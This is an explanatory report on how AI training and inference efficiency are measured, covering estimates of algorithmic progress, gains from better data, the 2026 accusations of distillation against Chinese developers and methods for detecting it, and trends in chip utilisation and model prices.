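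The lines are often based on a handful of models, and some of the results are absurd. One capability level in Scher's data implied a rate of 30,000× a year. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million× a year. Grok 4 may have been an inefficient model that reached the level first.

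The estimate also depends on the capability level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the method to programs that recognise objects in photographs. The compute needed to get 60% of the images right halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% it halved every 0.67 months. Early models could reach 60%, while only the newest had reached 88%, so the trend line for 88% covered a short burst of improvement.

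### Running old and new methods side by side

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by training old and new designs themselves. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Earlier work had treated this factor as a single number, but they allowed it to depend on the amount of compute, C:

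**new method with C ÷ f(C) compute = old method with C compute**

If f(C) is 3 at every scale, the innovation saves everyone two-thirds of their compute. If f(C) is 3 for a small model and 300 for a large one, a large company benefits far more from the innovation than a university laboratory does.

The first experiments undid one improvement at a time in a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and switching between common schedules for adjusting the speed of learning changed it by less than 5%.

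The improvements also produced a smaller combined gain than expected. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the changes made since 2017 alone, the predicted figure was 3.55 and the measured one was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern design work best together, so putting one old part back reduces efficiency more than that part did in its original design. An outsider who multiplied the gains reported in separate papers would therefore overestimate the total, here by a factor of nearly three.

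Even with generous allowances for better data and other innovations that the researchers did not test, these small-scale gains total less than 100, far short of 22,000. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the efficiency gap between them widens with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. The fitted curves imply that its advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

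They found one other change whose value depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published influential research advising developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" paper, named after the model it described, showed that developers should increase network size and training data in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

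Extending the curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives these factors:

- replacing LSTMs with Transformers: 352×
- correcting the balance of data and network size: 3.7×
- all the innovations whose value does not depend on scale: 2.6×

Together they make 3,360× (before rounding), or about 2.1× a year. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. They suggest that better data, other innovations and errors in their curves could explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between their total and 22,000. Ho's post for Epoch AI cites a total of over 20,000× and a rate of 2.23× a year from the same research, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. Those figures are for 10²³ FLOP and are not comparable with the current ones.

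The total depends on a very long extrapolation. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the largest experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 run was roughly 65,000 times as large. When the researchers varied the difference in slope between the two curves by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves anchored to their measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also tuned the LSTMs less thoroughly than the field has tuned Transformers over many years, so better settings might narrow the gap.

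If the finding holds, the usual estimates of yearly progress do not measure a steady flow of new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and nobody has another idea before 2025, but training runs keep growing. As the runs grow, so does the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, say by a factor of ten. A statistician would report a tenfold software gain over those seven years, even though the software had not changed.

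The measured rate therefore depends on which method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger "mixture of experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays about twice as high.

Even so, software might keep improving if developers could no longer increase their training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If they faced a fixed limit on compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

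### How much of the gain is better data?

The other main explanation for fast measured progress is that developers train on better data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. According to Epoch AI's summary of his evidence, developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily processed, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data, which suggests that it helps. But Millidge sees signs that new network designs and training procedures have begun to matter more than they did between 2022 and 2024.

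Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained new models with combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

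Together, the newest text and recipe gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. This is again well below the product of the separate gains, 12.0 × 3.7 = 44×.

Patel and Han warn against applying their result directly to frontier models. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected training text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Their test consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions, and they left out machine-written data. They also argue that recipes have mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, for instance by preventing calculations from becoming unstable, a benefit that experiments with small models hardly show.

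The cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a rough check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the model in 2019. Seven years later, the open-source project nanochat, whose code and data anyone can inspect, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* presents one breakdown of the saving as plausible: 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from code that suits the hardware. If the hardware figure is right, software improvements, including better data, contributed about 100×, or a little under 2× a year.

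### Why the estimates differ so much

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× (updated) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.4× (calculated from 7.5× in total) | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the capability frontier | 6× | 1–50× |
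| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (for its forecast of 20×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known pre-training innovations, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (calculated from the total) |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The two sets of experiments give the narrowest ranges but cover the least. Researchers who train their own models know exactly how much compute they used, but they can test only published methods, usually on small models. Studies of commercial models include companies' secret methods but rely on poor data about compute. The low estimates from experiments and the high estimates from commercial models could therefore both be accurate for the methods and models they cover.

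Post-training accounts for another part of the disagreement. The 2024 study deliberately excluded it, and the experiments did not test it. The studies of recent models capture some of its benefits because they use the scores of finished products, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a trend. An analyst who counts the benefits of post-training but not the compute it used attributes too much progress to software. This error was small when post-training used little compute, but it grows as developers use more. Nobody knows whether to expect another jump like the estimated tenfold saving from the first reasoning models.

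Developers also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a newer model may match an older one's score with far less compute but be less useful in practice. Ho lowers his estimate only slightly for this, because models apply much of what they learn to new tasks, but he says he cannot quantify the effect.

Company insiders can see far more than outsiders, but their published figures are not much more precise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that software gains came to about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that he counted some hardware gains as software. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that connecting them lowers its utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, they see a 1.5-fold gain from software. An outsider who assumes 60% throughout has already included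 that gain in the growth of training compute, and would count it twice by adding Amodei's figure.

Ho's best guess in early 2026, after reviewing the evidence, was that software improves by about 10× a year, counting all training compute including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He admits the figure might change from one day to the next. His estimate is higher than the 3× in his earlier paper mainly because it includes post-training and gives weight to the faster rates in newer data. A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests a slower rate of 2× to 5× a year. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a general knowledge test.

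Ho also doubts that a rate of 10× a year could have lasted long. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the second would be nearly a million times as efficient, although the two designs have much in common. Better data and scale dependence could each explain part of such a gap, but he is not convinced that together they explain all of it. He points out that capabilities also improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale dependence does.

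### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Estimating catch-up progress and frontier progress separately resolves much of the remaining disagreement. Catch-up progress determines how soon a smaller developer can afford a capability that the leaders already have. Frontier progress is the capability that better software adds to the most capable models for a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with a model that nobody built, such as one with the compute of 2026 and the methods of 2023.

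Developers who are catching up probably improve efficiency faster than those at the frontier, because they know the goal is achievable, can often read how others reached it, and may be able to train on a stronger model's outputs. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold among major developers during the study, but nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

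Software seems to have mattered less at the frontier. The study's best model was Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start and GPT-4.5 at the end, and GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. Scale accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. According to the regression, the extra compute alone could explain the whole improvement.

This result relies on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, because the model is closed. The regression also assumes that a software improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important improvements help more in larger training runs, some of the gain the regression attributes to compute came from software that only the largest developers could fully use. Testing this would take experiments thousands of times larger than theirs, which ran on eight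 older Nvidia chips for three days. Frontier developers have the necessary hardware and may already know the answer.

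## Can anyone tell when a model was trained on another model's outputs?

The company that runs the teacher model can often tell, because the queries are in its records. Anyone else has to infer distillation from similarities between the two models. Tests for such similarities work well in the laboratory but are much less certain when nobody knows which teachers a developer might have used. This matters because efficiency estimates usually leave out the teacher's compute.

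### How distillation works

A developer collects prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, such as finding faults in code. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it, because the student model can then learn the method as well as the result. The developer then filters the answers. It can run the code, check maths answers against known solutions, and have another model grade the rest. Finally, it trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, usually during post-training.

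A teacher model can also help train a student indirectly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers that used Claude models to invent tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade answers against a list of criteria. A student trained on grades isn't trained on the teacher's sentences, so it may not write like the teacher at all.

### What the student's compute leaves out

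The standard early example is DistilBERT, a 2019 model trained on the outputs of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training used 3% as much compute. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, so a developer starting from nothing would have needed 3% more compute than Google used for BERT, and would have got a slightly weaker model. An analyst who compared only the two training runs would instead conclude that developers had become about 33 times as efficient.

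The right figure depends on the purpose. A developer needs 3 units of compute if it already has access to a teacher and 103 if it doesn't. A teacher can also have many students. If BERT's compute were divided equally among ten, each student would account for 13 units, including its own 3. Analysts can't do this for a closed model because nobody outside the companies knows how many students it has had.

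Querying the teacher adds very little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, the largest campaign the company has measured. Suppose that each answer was 2,000 tokens long and that the teacher had 100 billion active parameters (both figures are guesses). Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so:

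151 × 10⁶ answers × 2,000 tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that developers A and B from the first section each used for training. It would still be below 1% if the answers were ten times as long. Almost all the compute missing from the student's account therefore went into training the teacher.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. In September it reported further campaigns by the same three companies and by four others. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each company.

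| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
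| SenseTime | not named | no count |

These counts are a poor guide to how much the students learned. Many exchanges did not become training examples. Anthropic believes that Zhipu used most of its traffic during ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. It also believes that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that far smaller collections can improve a student significantly.

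On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI joined in with an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

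Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the usage patterns that the agencies regard as signs of distillation:

- accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once
- an unusual ratio of subscriptions to automated use
- pools of accounts that behave in a coordinated way
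- sudden changes in the data that identify an account

The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies give no independent estimate. The figure could be accurate for the training run and still mislead readers about the cost of building such a model without another model's outputs.

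Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic describes only one attempt to distil Fable, by Zhipu, which abandoned it.

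The advisory and Anthropic's reports may not be independent evidence either. According to SecureWorld, the agencies cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and report that MiniMax redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic had published the MiniMax detail in February.

China rejected the charge the next day. A Ministry of Commerce statement, translated in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, calls the accusation baseless and describes distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use. The ministry accused Washington of double standards, saying that American developers have themselves disclosed that they distil Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the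 US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that it did not address the allegations against individual companies. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies did give names, models and methods, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic has likewise published its conclusions and counts but not the underlying logs. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips. The accusations may still be true, and the amount of specific detail makes them more credible, but a sceptical government could not verify them from public information.

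The best public evidence of distillation between rivals involves two American companies, xAI and OpenAI. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

### What a provider can learn from its logs

A provider has each query's text, arrival time and network address, as well as the means of payment. A single query may look harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations on the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. To identify the companies, Anthropic traced data attached to the requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched such data to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It noticed MiniMax's campaign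 before the company had released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published plans.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a monitor that searches queries for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. In tests on real chat traffic, it caught partly disguised campaigns in 50–96% of the test weeks. The monitor detects coordination rather than distillation, so a customer that tests a model from ten accounts looks much like a distiller. Some campaigns may also be statistically identical to ordinary use, and no monitor could find those from the queries alone.

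A provider's logs also can't show whether a rival trained on the answers it collected. Anthropic sometimes had unusually direct evidence of this because the developers also used Claude for engineering work. It reports that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. But SenseTime also trained on transcripts it had bought from data vendors, and in such cases the provider's logs identify whoever queried Claude, not the company that trained on the answers.

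### Testing the student

Researchers without logs can examine the suspected student instead. Their methods differ in how much they need to know beforehand.

A provider can make training on its model's outputs easier to detect by watermarking the model, which means using a secret key to bias its word choices very slightly. A student model trained on enough of the output picks up the same bias. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes how to test for this bias by querying the student, without access to its weights. The researchers tried 100 keys on 65 combinations of model and sampling setting unrelated to the watermarked teacher, and the false positive rate matched the level they had chosen beforehand.

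Knowing a test's error rate is valuable, but the rate must also be low. Suppose that a regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 were trained on the watermarked model's outputs, and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. Even if the test catches all 10, it will also flag four or five of the other 90, so nearly a third of the flagged models will be false positives. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives but might miss some of the 10. The method also cannot detect training on outputs that developers collected before the provider added the watermark.

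Other tests need no preparation by the provider. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to the same prompts to test whether one was derived from another, for example through fine-tuning. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. More prompts made it less precise, because it picked up weaker similarities between unrelated models. When the researchers named a suspected parent beforehand, almost every positive result was correct. However, a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so the two are more closely related than a model and one distilled from it.

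*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) tests for distillation itself with mixture-of-experts networks, whose separate parts are called experts. The researchers trained one network to imitate the suspected model and another to imitate the teacher, then compared which experts each network used. This identified distilled models with 100% accuracy in every category of task, but the suspects were all versions of one small model and the only teacher was DeepSeek-R1.

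Identifying which data a student model learned from is harder. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a method that scores how likely a question is to have been in the student's distillation set. Given one question from the set and one from outside it, the method ranked them correctly 85.5% of the time on one dataset. Five older methods scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

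The results are much less clear for commercial models whose history is unknown. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) looked for possible teachers of DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It describes its results as preliminary because the candidate teachers have probably learned from one another. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier version of QwQ may both show the influence of OpenAI's o1, which is also a plausible teacher for gpt-oss. If gpt-oss resembles R1, it may have learned from R1, or both may have learned from o1.

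None of these tests measures how much of a student's capability came from its teacher. An analyst would need to know that to correct an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, but a positive result would indicate only that the estimate is too high.

### What outsiders can tell from the text

Outsiders without logs or a testing laboratory can still examine what a model writes. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) trained a classifier on writing by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The classifier attributed the writing of two models trained on GPT outputs to GPT, although they were built on different base models. For four commercial models with no reported teacher, it also attributed most of the writing to a single family, about as strongly as it did for the known students. But it was trained on only three families, so it could not attribute writing to any other.

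In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to name the author of a text, without giving them a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least 97% of texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. All three attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3, so Moonshot's models seem to have changed.

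A model that does not recognise an author may guess a familiar name. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases in which open-weight models were mistaken for Claude. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but found few of Claude's habits in them. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are different, because all three detectors noted the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. The researchers describe these results as consistent with reports of distillation. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because a model could also pick up another model's style from the large amount of chatbot text on the web.

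Style can also fail to reveal a teacher. The detectors attributed most texts by MiniMax M3 to GPT, although the agencies list Claude and Gemini models as the teachers of its predecessor, M2. MiniMax may have changed teachers. It is also possible that M3 learned a lot about programming from Claude without learning to write stories like it. The detectors analyzed stories, news articles and opinion pieces, whereas Anthropic says MiniMax was targeting coding and tool use.

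### Teachers that keep no outside log

Anthropic says that frontier developers regularly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The queries never leave the company's computers, so no other provider has a record of them. A resemblance between the two models is only weak evidence of distillation, since the same engineers probably trained both on much of the same data. Outsiders depend on the company to disclose the practice. If it does not, they may attribute a small model's low training compute to a breakthrough in algorithms, even though the company distilled it from a much larger model that it never released.

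Models with open weights, which anyone can download, create the same gap between companies. A developer can run the teacher on its own chips, so the teacher's maker has no queries to examine and no account to suspend. Researchers can still test a suspected student against an open teacher, with unlimited queries to the teacher, but they first have to identify it as a possible teacher. Popular open models have thousands of adapted versions, and a student of any of them may resemble the original.

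### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. This figure is a better measure of how soon a capability becomes available to anyone with enough chips to run it than of how far behind the developers of open models are, although people often use it to judge those developers, many of which are Chinese. A regulator worried about misuse needs to know how soon capabilities become available, whether or not the developers used distillation.

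An analyst cannot tell from the lag how well those developers would do alone. Suppose the leading closed developer stops work and shuts off access to its models. A developer four months behind should draw level in about four months and then move ahead if it has relied on its own discoveries, but it may never draw level if it has relied on the leader's outputs. Knowing its training compute may not help the analyst tell which is true, because the developer could have had the same number of chips in either case.

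American officials and companies lean towards the second account. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that observers wrongly take it as proof that these developers can innovate around chip restrictions. The counts of exchanges make some dependence likely, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published an estimate of how long the lag would be without it.

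Outsiders also measure the lag from the closed model's release, because they can't test it before then. Customers can't query it before then either, so a company that holds a model back for six months also delays anyone who wants to distil it. The published lag might stay at four months while the open models' lag behind the company's best internal model grew to ten.

Changes in access could provide better evidence. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. If several providers took such steps and open models then fell further behind, especially in coding and reasoning, that would suggest that the open models' developers had depended on distillation. Analysts would still have to rule out other causes, such as a shortage of chips or a sudden advance by the leading developers.

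## Are gains from inference methods and compilers visible from outside?

Outsiders can see some effects of better inference methods and compilers, but they can rarely identify the cause. Any customer can time a model's answers and read the provider's price list. But a faster or cheaper answer may come from better code, better chips, a smaller model or a lower profit margin. A provider can also keep its savings as profit and leave its prices unchanged.

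### How developers make answers cheaper

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. When the chip serves a single user, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's computing capacity sits idle. Many inference methods either reduce the amount of data read or use the idle capacity.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The chip then has less data to read, and many recent chips also calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits. However, rounding the weights can make the model's answers worse.

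Batching processes many users' requests together, so each reading of the model's weights serves all of them. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* reports that large batches produce the most tokens per chip, but each user's answer arrives more slowly.

Caching saves the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. It matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor, because they need the whole history of the task at each step. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes a typical agent workload that Epoch AI uses to compare chips, in which 262,000 tokens are already in the cache and each request adds about 1,000. Without the cache, the model would have to process about 260 times as many tokens per request. SemiAnalysis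 points out that caching takes careful engineering, because the system must send each conversation to a machine that holds its history and move old histories to slower memory when the chips run out of space.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Checking five tokens takes the large model little longer than writing one, because it reads its weights once in either case. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, so accurate guesses save time without changing the quality of the answers.

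Better kernels and compilers make the same calculation run faster, in training as well as inference. FlashAttention, a well-known example, reorganises a Transformer's attention step, which relates tokens to one another, so that the chip moves less data to and from its main memory.

### How developers buy better answers

Other methods use more compute per answer. The simplest is to let the model reason for longer. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested this with language models that direct a robot handling objects. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate by 14.6 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 17.2, for about $0.90 more per attempt.

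A developer can also run the model several times and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Ten attempts take ten times the compute, and they help only if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a test that runs the code. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller.

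Agents can use far more compute than either method, because they spend hours reading files, running programs and correcting their own mistakes. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 210.7 million tokens per attempt on a test of long engineering tasks.

### Nearly four times the output from the same chips

Suppose that a developer has a fixed number of chips and makes three improvements. Better kernels raise output by a factor of 1.3, lower-precision arithmetic by 2 and speculative decoding by 1.5. If the gains multiply:

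**1.3 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.9**

A site that produced a million answers a day now produces 3.9 million with the same chips and cooling equipment. If the chips were already busy, it also draws about the same power. An analyst with satellite images and electricity records would see no change.

In practice the total gain is often smaller, because an improvement speeds up only part of the work. Suppose calculations that benefit from all three improvements take 70% of the time per answer, and communication between chips, which none of them speeds up, takes the other 30%. The new time is 70 ÷ 3.9 + 30 = 48% of the old, so output rises by a factor of 2.1.

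Some methods also compete for the same idle capacity. Speculative decoding works well when the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare, but a large batch already uses most of it. Other methods reinforce each other, as when quantisation frees memory for larger batches. To estimate the total gain, an outsider would need to know how the developer combined the methods as well as the published gain from each.

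### Testing software on the same hardware

The cleanest way to measure software gains is to run the same model on the same chips with old and new code. MLPerf Inference, the industry's standard speed test, could in principle show this, because companies submit new results in each round. But MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs it, announced that five of the eleven data-centre tests in version 6.0 were new or updated, so only the other six allow a straightforward comparison with the previous round. One of the five, based on DeepSeek-R1, now includes a scenario that permits speculative decoding.

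SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* also criticizes benchmarks that rarely change because they soon go out of date and participants often submit software written specially for the test. SemiAnalysis runs its own benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), every night on chips from several makers. If the score rises while the chip and model stay the same, the software must have improved.

Chips may run well below their potential for some time after they go on sale. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how much inference a chip can do from its FLOP/s, its memory and its links to other chips. The index doesn't account for how mature the software is. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that when Epoch checked the index against Moonshot's Kimi K3 running on Nvidia's GB300,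 the measured output was about half the estimate. If immature software explains the gap, better code could double the output of chips already installed. Alternatively, the index may overestimate what the chip can do.

InferenceX tests serving software that anyone can obtain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can write their own serving software for their closed models, and public benchmarks do not measure how well it works.

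### How much has low-level code sped up training?

In the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes estimated that low-level optimisations had made training up to 20 times as efficient. A commenter replied that utilisation had hardly changed in six years and gave these figures:

| Model or system | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
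| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The highest figure is 1.8 times the lowest, and the figures do not rise steadily. Five examples are a small sample, and the commenter says Claude wrote most of the reply, with many human corrections. But Byrnes accepted the point and revised his post. He now says a factor of 20 is plausible only compared with an early, "slapdash" version of the same training setup. He would expect perhaps another factor of 3 many months later, once engineers have made the easy improvements.

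Both estimates can be right, because they use different baselines. As clusters grow, engineers have to keep improving the code to hold utilisation steady, and an outsider who compares yearly figures sees none of this work.

Because utilisation is stable, an analyst who assumes 30% to 55% when estimating training compute will seldom be far wrong. A developer's secret gains from higher utilisation are also limited, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A developer that already achieves 40% can improve by at most a factor of 2.5.

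Utilisation does not capture every gain. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can leave utilisation at 40% while the chip performs almost twice as many operations per second. Calling this a hardware or a software gain is partly a matter of taste, since the chip has to support the format and engineers have to make it work without making the model worse.

Individual speed-ups can also sound more important than they are. According to Byrnes, FlashAttention made some training setups three times as fast, but others gained less. A second commenter notes that the threefold gain applies to the attention step, while the rest of a Transformer is mostly matrix multiplications that already run fairly efficiently. If attention took 30% of the time, making it three times as fast would make the whole run only 1.25 times as fast.

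### Can prices reveal software progress?

Prices are public, so they are an obvious place to look for gains that companies do not disclose. All the major studies find that the price of a given level of performance is falling, but their estimates of how fast differ greatly.

Epoch AI tracked the price per token at equal performance from April 2023 to March 2025 and reports that it fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the performance level. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. He found that this cost has fallen by 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, since 2023. He looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

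That average may overstate the current rate. DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* says that the price decline slowed from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later, or from about 75× to about 5× a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the pre-2023 part of Epoch's price curve is extrapolated.

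*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5× to 10× a year. It combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, then focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

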